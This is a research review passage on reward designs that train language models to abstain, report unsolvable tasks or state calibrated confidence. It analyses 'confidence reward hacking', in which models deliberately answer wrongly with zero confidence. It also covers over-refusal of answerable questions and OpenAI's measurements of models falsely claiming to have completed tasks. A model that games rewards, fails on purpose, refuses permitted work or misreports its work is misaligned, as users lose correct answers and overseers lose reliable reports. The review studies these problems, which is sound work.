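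These differences are not strong evidence against the penalty. Peng and colleagues had the computing budget for only one training run in their main experiments. With a few hundred unsolvable test tasks, the standard error of a score near 85% is about two points before counting variation between runs (own calculation). The 0.7-point difference for Qwen3-4B could easily be due to chance. The 4.1-point difference for Qwen3-1.7B is harder to attribute to chance, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

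The mean score also doesn't measure the harm that the penalty is supposed to reduce. On a solvable task, a false report and a wrong answer both count as failures, so the mean would stay the same if the penalty replaced some false reports with wrong answers. Measuring that benefit would require the rate of false reports on solvable tasks.

That rate would also help in interpreting a high rate of correct reports. A model that called every task unsolvable would solve 0% of the solvable tasks and correctly report 100% of the unsolvable ones, for a mean of 50 (own calculation). Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly below 50 when trained with the penalty, although it could still solve some tasks.

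The mazes in the paper's first version show the difficulty most clearly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B correctly reported 91.0% of the unsolvable mazes as unsolvable and solved 3.6% of the solvable ones. After 360 steps of UnsolvableRL, those rates were 96.8% and 8.6%. The model could have produced similar figures, both before and after training, by calling almost every maze unsolvable.

### Capability collapse

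The penalty had a much larger effect when the training mixture contained no unsolvable tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, it cut the rate of correct reports from 68.8% to 4.2%, which Peng and colleagues call "capability collapse."

The first version of the paper attributed the collapse to the lack of unsolvable tasks in training. After 60 steps on solvable tasks alone, Qwen3-1.7B reported only 1.5% of unsolvable test tasks as unsolvable, compared with 75.9% after 60 steps on both kinds. The penalty was probably still in place in that experiment, because the first version describes removing only the unsolvable tasks. In the later four-way comparison, which separates the two factors, removing the unsolvable tasks caused a collapse in this model only when the penalty was also applied.

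The way GRPO compares answers within a group probably explains this. Qwen3-1.7B fails most of the solvable puzzles, so many of its groups contain no correct answer, and in those groups only the penalty discourages the model from reporting that a puzzle is unsolvable. If the training mixture has no unsolvable tasks, no other group encourages such reports again. A designer who penalises false reports should therefore also include unsolvable tasks.

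Correct reports can also collapse without a penalty for false ones, as they did in Llama3-8B-Distill when it trained only on solvable tasks. Its accuracy rose in the same run, and any group with a correct answer discourages false reports even without the penalty. But correct reports rose in both Qwen models with the same training, so this pressure does not always reduce them.

The first version also proposed a cause for the collapse in small models, which it called gradient interference. The revised paper leaves this hypothesis out. It treats the model's tendency to report a task *x* as a single score,

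$$h(x) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

where φ(x) is the set of features with which the model represents the task and *w* is a set of weights. A higher score makes a report more likely. When training discourages a report on a solvable task $x_s$, it changes *w* in the direction opposite to that task's features. The score for an unsolvable task $x_u$ then changes in proportion to

$$-\alpha \, P(\text{report} \mid x_s)\; \phi(x_s) \cdot \phi(x_u),$$

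where α is the learning rate. The last product is large if the model represents the two tasks in similar ways and close to zero if their features are unrelated. So if the representations are similar, learning not to report solvable tasks also makes the model less likely to report unsolvable ones. Peng and colleagues suggested that larger models keep the two kinds of task apart, while smaller ones rely on shared cues such as the topic or the complexity of the sentences.

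This is a simple case of the coupling between tasks that Bottman and Oblomkov describe. The derivation assumes that training discourages every report that a solvable task is unsolvable. The penalty does roughly this, so the hypothesis fits the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B. It fits less well without a penalty, because groups without a correct answer then don't discourage these reports.

The suggestion about model size is more doubtful. Llama3-8B-Distill is about twice the size of Qwen3-4B, but it collapsed and Qwen3-4B did not. The two models come from different families, so size could still matter among otherwise similar models. Peng and colleagues did not measure the features themselves and left that to future work.

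### Checking the reason for a report

UnsolvableRL rewards a correct report even if the model gives a bad reason for it. In Abstain-R1, published in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026, Liang and colleagues make most of the reward depend on the reason. They train a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write "I don't know" when a question has no reliable answer and then to explain what is missing or wrong. This response works as an unsolvability report, although "I don't know" sounds like an abstention, because the phrase is rewarded only on unanswerable questions and the explanation is a claim about the question.

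One of their examples gives a positive number *x* with cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A model that ignores *y* might answer with *x*² alone, which is about 0.618 (own calculation). A useful report must identify the missing value of *y*. A report that points to some other detail is still correct that the question has no answer, but it doesn't help the user fix the question.

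The total reward has a part for format and a part for content:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{ans}} & \text{if the question is answerable} \\ r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{ref}} & \text{if it is unanswerable} \end{cases}$$

The format part is 1 for a response with the required layout and 0 otherwise. A well-formed response gets 1 whether it answers or reports that the task is unsolvable, so the format part does not affect that choice. The content part has these values.

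| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | cannot occur |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a rejected reason | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with an accepted reason | −1 | 1 |

Rewarding the reason makes unsupported reports less attractive. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable. If the model is certain to give an acceptable reason when the question is unanswerable, reporting has a higher expected reward than answering when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%. If its reason is certain to fail, that probability must exceed 83% (own calculation).

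Checking the reason also lets the model keep learning once it reports every unanswerable question. If all five responses in a group say "I don't know", a reward for the phrase alone gives each the same score. If the reward also requires an accepted reason and two of the five give one, those two have an advantage of 1.22 and the other three −0.82 (own calculation using GRPO's formula). The paper calls its algorithm GRPO, but its list of settings names a different way of calculating advantages, so the actual values may have differed.

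#### The verifier

No simple program can decide whether an explanation is right, so Liang and colleagues use a second language model, xVerify, which also has 3 billion parameters. They rewrite each question to ask why the original is unanswerable, and xVerify compares the trained model's explanation with a reference explanation written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Since each question has only one reference, xVerify may reject a valid reason that differs from it. The questions used for reinforcement learning come from Song, Shi and Zhao's SUM dataset, so they also contain that dataset's labelling errors.

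Liang and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions with those of o4-mini, a stronger model they used for the final evaluation. Of 174 explanations for SUM questions, o4-mini accepted 153 and the verifier accepted 61, including only two that o4-mini rejected. Liang and colleagues argue that this strictness makes the verifier harder to exploit.

The same strictness reduces the extra reward for a correct explanation. The verifier accepted 39% of these SUM explanations when o4-mini labeled them correct and 10% when it labeled them wrong. Correct explanations therefore received about 0.2 more reward on average than wrong ones, although the design allows a difference of 0.7 (own calculation).

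Outside SUM, the verifier accepted 60 of the 158 explanations that o4-mini rejected, or 38% (own calculation). Training with it on those other subjects would reward many bad explanations, at least by o4-mini's standard.

#### What the training achieved

The model first learned to imitate about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues removed parts of this process one at a time and tested each version on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from several subjects. The figures are percentages.

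| Version | Answerable, correct | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused with correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Imitation only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| No reward for the reason | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
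| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The model learned to give reasons mostly from imitation. Reinforcement learning without imitation taught it to refuse 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, but only 8.5% of them with a correct reason. The reward can reinforce an acceptable reason only when the model gives one, which almost never happens without imitation.

After imitation training, reinforcement learning raised the share of unanswerable questions refused with a correct reason from 37.0% to 50.2%, even without an extra reward for the reason. Adding that reward raised the share by another 4.9 points. Part of that gain came from refusing more often. Among the unanswerable questions that the model refused, the share with a correct reason was 71% after imitation, 78% after reinforcement learning without the extra reward and 81% with it (own calculation). This is some evidence that rewarding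 the reason improves it, but the effect in this experiment was small.

Including unanswerable questions in training had a much larger effect. Without them, the model refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable test questions, consistent with the earlier evidence that training only on answerable questions leaves a model with little ability to refuse.

Training on unanswerable questions also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Liang and colleagues say that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% correctly, against 57.2% for the full method. The full method refused about 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions and answered about 10 points fewer correctly, so roughly half of the extra refusals probably replaced correct answers (own calculation).

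Training has a much smaller advantage when the untrained model gets a good prompt instead of an ordinary one. Liang and colleagues gave the untrained model five worked examples, one of them an unanswerable question. It then refused 59.2% of the unanswerable test questions and gave a correct reason on 44.4%. The full method still did better on both measures, was more accurate, and refused fewer answerable questions.

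Abstain-R1 also refused more unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, which refused 52.2%. But when DeepSeek-R1 did refuse, its reason was correct 89.1% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Abstain-R1. The test somewhat favours Abstain-R1, because the reference explanations came from the same procedure as the training examples, and because Liang and colleagues used results on part of the test set to choose which version of the model to carry forward from the imitation stage.

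#### The penalty for refusing answerable questions

Liang and colleagues tested penalties of 0, −0.5 and −1 for refusing an answerable question. Peng and colleagues' sweep did not include a penalty of 0.

| Penalty | Answerable, correct | Answerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused | Unanswerable, refused with correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| −0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
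| −1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Here the penalty clearly reduced over-refusal. Without it, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions and its accuracy fell by 11 points. Even then, the model did not refuse every question. The largest penalty gave better results than the middle one on all four measures, which may reflect chance differences between runs.

The penalty made much less difference to accuracy on the puzzles in UnsolvableQA. One likely reason is that a model can check a Game24 expression or a route through a maze before answering, while it often cannot check a fact or a medical judgement. A model that is unsure whether its answer is right has more to gain from a refusal that carries no penalty. The two experiments also differ in their models, data and imitation stage, so this explanation needs a direct test.

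Here too, the ranking depends on the score. By the mean of correct answers and refused unanswerable questions, the version with no penalty scores best, at 64.3 against 62.7 for a penalty of −1. If only refusals with a correct reason count, the version with the penalty of −1 scores higher, at 56.2 against 55.0 (own calculation). Neither mean includes an extra deduction for refusing a question that the model could have answered.

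### Honest admission on infeasible tasks

At least one large developer has used a related reward in a released model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company says that it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible to complete and rewarded it for honestly admitting this. OpenAI chose settings in which its earlier reasoning models had often made false claims:

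- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or tasks too large for it to finish
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made return errors
- requests with important content removed, such as a question about an image that was not there

Most of these labels are easy to obtain. A designer who removes the image knows it is missing and doesn't need a solver or a language model to prove it. The oversized coding task is different because it is beyond the model's ability, but another model might be able to finish it. A question about a missing image is unsolvable as it stands. OpenAI describes a single reward for admitting that a task is of either kind.

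OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor, o3. For the first three tests in the table, the figure is the share of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive, so lower is better. For AbstentionBench, it is the share of refusals among questions that require one, so higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
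| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |
| AbstentionBench | 53% | 44% |

The improvement was largest on tests that closely resemble the training settings. It was only nine points on AbstentionBench, which covers a much wider range of questions. This suggests that learning to report a missing image or a broken tool does not carry over fully to other flawed questions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, since the two models differ in many other ways. These tests also do not measure over-refusal, so a model that reported every task as unsolvable would do well on all of them.

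OpenAI was still testing for deceptive behaviour in March 2026, when it published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By then it had added a test for requesting unnecessary confirmations, a behaviour it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In a separate experiment, which DeepLearning.AI describes in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to confess, when asked, whether its previous response had broken any instructions. Because the confession comes after the response, it could help a user discover a false claim but would not by itself prevent one.

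## Rewarding admitted uncertainty: fixed payments and stated confidence

A designer who can check a model's answers can reward abstention without knowing whether a task is solvable. One approach is to give a fixed reward for "I don't know". Another is to ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is correct, then score that probability.

### A fixed payment for abstaining

In *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019), Godin and colleagues proposed a reward with three values for question-answering systems trained by reinforcement learning. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues say in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) that this work improved precision and reduced invented answers, but note that it predates modern instruction-tuned language models.

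TruthRL (Wei et al.) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold rule, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A two-valued reward gives no training signal in a group with one abstention and one false answer. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the false answer −1, so their advantages are +1 and −1 (own calculation).

In larger groups, an abstention has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The table gives the advantage of a single abstention in a group of eight (own calculation).

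| Other seven responses | Reward +1 / −1 | Reward +1 / 0 / −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 1 wrong | −1.73 | −0.90 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong | −0.38 | +0.90 |
| 7 wrong | 0 | +2.65 |

The payment is fixed, but its effect depends on how well the model is currently doing on the question. Wei and colleagues found that, during training, the share of abstentions rose in groups without a correct answer and fell in groups with at least one. They describe groups with a correct answer as penalising abstention, although the middle row shows that this isn't always true.

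Their prompt also asks the model to reply "invalid question" when a question rests on a false premise, and "I don't know" when it is uncertain. The reward of 0 applies only to "I don't know", while "invalid question" is compared with the reference like any other answer.

### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. In one setting the models answered from memory, and in the other ("with retrieval") they also received up to 50 web pages. They were tested on CRAG and three other question sets, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was used to check whether each answer matched the reference. These are the percentages for the Llama model, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

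| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with retrieval | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | Two-valued reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Average of four sets, no retrieval | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| | Two-valued reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL more than halved the rate of wrong answers and also raised accuracy. The two-valued reward raised accuracy more than TruthRL did, so the gain doesn't come from the reward for abstaining. Without retrieval, where the question itself gives the model less to learn from, average accuracy fell slightly.

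On CRAG with retrieval, TruthRL gave 20.1 points fewer wrong answers and 3.7 points fewer correct ones than the two-valued reward. If the two models otherwise knew the same things, only about 16% of the withheld answers would have been right. Someone would prefer the two-valued reward only if they considered a wrong answer less than a fifth as bad as a correct answer is good (own calculation).

The results are weaker on MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning. Without retrieval, the Llama model answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% wrongly, so it would have earned more by abstaining on every question. A model that had learned to answer only when it was more than 50% likely to be right would give more correct answers than wrong ones. The threshold therefore did not transfer fully to harder questions from outside the training set.

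The gains were smaller in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that started with fewer errors. Its rate of wrong answers on CRAG fell from 27.1% to 18.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike the training data, TruthRL lowered the Llama model's error rate from 16.3% to 12.7% without reducing accuracy.

The method of checking answers during training had a large effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers with a simple rule, the resulting model gave 3.6% wrong answers and scored −3.6 on accuracy minus errors. Its accuracy was therefore zero, and it abstained on about 96% of questions (own calculation). They say the language model is better at recognising partial correctness and finer errors. A likely mechanism is that a rule rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes the reward for answering lower than it should be. If the rule recognised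 only half of the correct answers, even a model that was always right would get no more reward on average from answering than from abstaining (own calculation).

#### Knowledge labels and reasoning rewards

Wei and colleagues tried to improve the reward by basing it partly on which questions the model could not answer. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each question and labelled the question "out of knowledge" if none was correct. On those questions, an abstention earned +1 and any other response earned −1.

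Under the two-valued reward, the labels lowered the average error rate with retrieval from 47.7% to 38.3%. Under the three-valued reward, the error rate hardly changed (18.8% without the labels and 18.9% with them), and the average score for accuracy minus errors fell from 25.6 to 23.2.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns. GRPO's arithmetic supports this. If a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and −1. The labels therefore have no effect until the model finds a correct answer to a question it previously could not answer, and then they penalise that answer (own calculation). The drop in the score may also be partly due to chance.

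Training on fixed examples has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues used the same kind of labels for Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For out-of-knowledge questions, the preferred response was "I don't know". The method averaged −10.1 for accuracy minus errors. Rebuilding the pairs after each round raised the score to 12.6 in the third round, but it dropped to −2.0 in the fourth.

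They also tried rewarding the quality of the reasoning, using a language model to judge whether it was useful. They combined this score with the ordinary reward in three ways. The last column is the share of responses whose reasoning the judge found useful.

| Reward on CRAG, with retrieval | Accuracy minus errors | Wrong | Useful reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TruthRL | 37.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 |
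| Multiply by 1 + reasoning score | 37.0 | 19.4 | 54.7 |
| Add half the reasoning score | 36.1 | 19.1 | 59.1 |
| Multiply by the reasoning score, correct answers only | 35.6 | 19.3 | 55.1 |

None of the combinations improved the main score, and only the one that added the reasoning score improved the reasoning. The formulas' odd effects may explain this. Multiplying by 1 + the reasoning score gives a wrong answer −2 if its reasoning is useful and −1 if it isn't. Applying the score only to correct answers gives 0 to a correct answer with poor reasoning, the same as an abstention (own calculation).

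### Changing the size of the payment

If models respond to rewards as the threshold rule predicts, a larger reward for abstaining should make them withhold answers with a higher chance of being right. Wei and colleagues trained the Llama model with three values of this reward and tested it on CRAG with retrieval. The thresholds and the percentages of correct answers were calculated for this report.

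| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the payment from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by 1.1, so about 13% of the newly withheld answers would have been right. The rule predicts between 25% and 50%. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1, so about 63% of the newly withheld answers would have been right, compared with a predicted 50% to 75% (own calculation). The second result fits the rule well, while the first is below the predicted range, though in the right direction. Each figure depends on the difference between two training runs.

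Wei and colleagues conclude that a payment of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, which they measure as accuracy minus errors. This measure is the same as the training reward with a payment of 0. If an abstention is instead worth half a point, the model trained with a payment of 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 against 49.2 (own calculation). The experiment therefore doesn't identify a payment that is best for every use.

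Jha and colleagues tested a wider range of rewards for abstaining, keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. They trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct using GRPO with a group size of eight for up to 500 steps. One of their datasets was MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, to which they added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Each cell below gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

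| Payment for abstaining | Threshold | Granite (2B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models moved in the predicted direction at every step. With a payment of −0.5, the threshold is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. A model should therefore never abstain at this payment, and neither model abstained.

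Granite answered almost every question until the threshold passed its average accuracy of about 47%, then abstained on 78% of them. A model would behave this way if it could barely tell the questions it knew from the ones it didn't. Qwen changed more gradually, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 61% at the lowest payment to 82% at the highest (own calculation). This suggests it was better at recognising which answers to withhold.

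Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention payments between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without severe loss of accuracy. Qwen's results partly support this, although its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 48.0% at the top of the range. Granite's results do not support it, because at 0.3 the model abstained on every question. Its reward was therefore 0.30 per question, while the version trained with a payment of 0 would have earned 0.32 under the same payoffs (own calculation). Granite gave up all its correct answers but lost only 0.02 in reward per question. It would also have had trouble getting out of this abstention trap, since a group of eight abstentions provides no learning signal.

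The test set had only about 100 questions, so the standard error is about five percentage points for figures near 50% (own calculation). The large shifts in the table far exceed this error, but many differences between neighbouring payments do not.

#### When the payment has little effect

A reward for abstaining can only reinforce abstentions that the model produces. On the MATH dataset of open-ended competition problems, untrained Granite abstained 0.03% of the time, so only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention (own calculation). Training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining raised its accuracy from 46% to 66%, and the trained model never abstained.

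Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first training the model to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. Its error rate was about half the original, but it gave far fewer correct answers than with reinforcement learning alone.

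They also tried choosing the "I don't know" examples from questions the model had got wrong. With this preparation, abstentions on MATH rose from 5.4% at a payment of −0.95 to 44.4% at −0.5 and 96.1% at 0. On MedMCQA, Granite abstained on only 4% to 8% of questions at every payment from −0.5 to 0.1 after the same preparation, whereas without it Granite had abstained on 78% at a payment of 0. The payoffs alone cannot explain that difference. A model's starting behaviour can determine whether training reaches the reward-maximising behaviour that the threshold rule describes.

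### Scoring a stated probability

A fixed reward for abstaining trains the model to abstain below one particular level of confidence. To make the model more cautious later, the developer has to retrain it. If the model instead states the probability that its answer is correct, users can set their own threshold, provided the probabilities can be trusted.

The two best-known ways of scoring a stated probability are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Let *q* be the stated probability, and let *a* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

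$$\text{Brier} = (a-q)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -a\ln q-(1-a)\ln(1-q).$$

Both are penalties, so lower is better (own calculation).

| Stated probability | Brier, correct | Brier, wrong | Log, correct | Log, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no upper limit.

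Both scores are "proper", meaning that the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. For the Brier score, if the answer has a chance *p* of being correct, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it disappears when *q* = *p*. The second term remains even then. It is largest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1 (own calculation). A model can therefore avoid any penalty by always being wrong and stating zero confidence, just as it can by always being right and stating full confidence. The logarithmic score has the same property.

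#### Combining correctness with the Brier score

In Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty:

$$r=a-(q-a)^2.$$

A confident correct answer earns nearly 1 and a confident wrong answer nearly −1. A wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0.

They prove that, for any given answer, this reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability that the answer is correct. They also prove that, if the model states the true probability for every answer, the answer most likely to be correct earns the highest average reward.

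It may seem that the two parts of the reward should conflict, because a model could reduce its Brier penalty by giving an answer that it knows is wrong. The average reward shows why this doesn't pay:

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

If the stated probability is honest, the last term is zero and the expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*. Suppose a model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. Giving that answer with an honest probability earns 0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of zero earns 0. Under the Brier penalty alone, the honest answer would earn −0.24 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher (own calculation).

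The same proof fails for the logarithmic score because its penalty is unbounded. Damani and colleagues show that similar rewards exist for any bounded proper score, as long as the correctness term is large enough to outweigh the score.

#### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed neither of the two relevant paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third and both for the rest, so that the model would often lack the information it needed to answer. The model reasoned, gave an answer, analysed its uncertainty and then stated a probability.

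On the ordinary HotpotQA test, RLCR was about as accurate as training for correctness alone, at 62.1% against 63.0%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 on this test and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. This error is the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by stated probability.

The comparison slightly favours RLCR, because the other model never had to state a probability during training. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether that model's answers were correct, reached a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA. But averaged over six question sets outside the training data, the classifier's error was 0.24 and RLCR's was 0.21. The model trained for correctness alone had an error of 0.46, worse than the untrained model's 0.40.

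To decide when to abstain, a model also needs to give higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. AUROC measures this, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other datasets. Averaging the probabilities that the model trained for correctness assigned to the words of its answer scored 0.72 on HotpotQA but only 0.60 on the others. RLCR is thus much better at calibration than at identifying individual errors.

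### Why the correctness term is needed

Damani and colleagues gave the theoretical reason for including correctness in the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show what happens without it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards on two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and on two versions of HotpotQA, one of which they modified by removing two paragraphs at random, so some questions lacked relevant information.

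The table shows accuracy in percent. "Log" and "Brier" here are penalties subtracted from the reward.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 21.0 |
| Log only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + log | 27.5 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 9.6 |
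| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31.4 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 20.9 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 31.2 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 20.3 |

With either penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset, even on easy BigMath problems that the model trained for correctness solved 95% of the time. A model that is always wrong and reports almost no confidence in its answers is nearly perfectly calibrated, so a calibration score alone would make this look like a success.

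Tan and colleagues explain the collapse as "confidence reward hacking". Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being correct but would get a higher reward if its chance were 10% and it stated 10%. It can make a real attempt a quarter of the time, write nonsense otherwise, and always state 10%. Its stated confidence is then accurate, and its reward is higher than if it had tried its best every time. Under a pure Brier or logarithmic penalty, any model that isn't always right maximizes its reward by never being correct and stating a confidence of zero. In some responses from the end of training, the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

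They trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B on modified HotpotQA. They report that these models' results also largely agree with the theory.

#### Which combined rewards avoided the collapse

Even with a correctness term, the full logarithmic penalty and the doubled Brier penalty both reduced accuracy on DeepMath to almost zero. Tan and colleagues prove a condition that separates the safe rewards from these two. For a proper score, a correct answer given with the lowest possible confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer given with the same confidence. Under RLCR both earn 0. With a doubled Brier penalty, the correct answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so a model with little confidence in its answer earns more if that answer is wrong.

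The condition also explains why a small logarithmic penalty worked. The logarithmic score has no bound of its own, but the lowest confidence the model could express was 1 in 202, which limited the penalty to ln 202, about 5.3. Multiplying by 0.19 reduces this to about 1, which the point for correctness just offsets (own calculation).

The theory also predicts fairly well where the failures occur. With a doubled Brier penalty, giving up earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt when the chance of success is below 50%. With a full logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. On modified HotpotQA, accuracy fell by a larger proportion on hard questions than on easy ones. On unmodified HotpotQA, where the model trained for correctness scored 66%, neither reward caused much damage.

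Hard BigMath problems are an exception. The model solved only about a third of them, yet the doubled Brier penalty hardly lowered its accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave the question of exactly when hacking occurs to future work.

A reward that avoids the incentive to fail can still lead to poor training results. Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores that earns *q* for a correct answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. It meets their condition, but accuracy on hard DeepMath problems was only 29.2%, compared with 41.9% when training rewarded correctness alone. This may be because the hybrid rewards progress on difficult problems only weakly. Improving from a 30% to a 40% chance of success adds 0.10 to the average reward under correctness alone, 0.07 under RLCR and 0.04 under the hybrid (own calculation). Accuracy on DeepMath follows the same order,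 with RLCR slightly below correctness alone.

Tan and colleagues designed some safe rewards that penalise overstating a probability less than understating it, and others that do the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the direction the theory predicted. If a model can't learn to state exact probabilities, the designer can therefore choose a reward that favours the less harmful error.

### From a stated probability to an abstention

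RLCR's reward is the average of a family of fixed-payment rewards that includes TruthRL's. Suppose each question has a hidden threshold *t*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the model counts as answering only if its stated probability exceeds *t*. A correct answer earns 2(1 − *t*), a wrong one −2*t* and an abstention 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a correct answer with stated probability *q* earns 2*q* − *q*² and a wrong one −*q*², which is RLCR's reward. At *t* = 0.5 the payoffs are +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is TruthRL's reward (own calculation). Tan and colleagues prove the general version, that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalties over confidence targets produces rewards that don't encourage deliberate errors.

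Wei and colleagues object that a model like RLCR always answers, so even with perfect calibration it still produces false statements on questions beyond its knowledge. This is true if people read the answer and ignore the stated confidence. But a program can hide any answer below a chosen probability, with a different cutoff for a medical question than for a quiz. The cutoff is only as reliable as the probabilities, and RLCR's average calibration error of 0.21 outside its training data is large enough to make a nominal 80% cutoff misleading.

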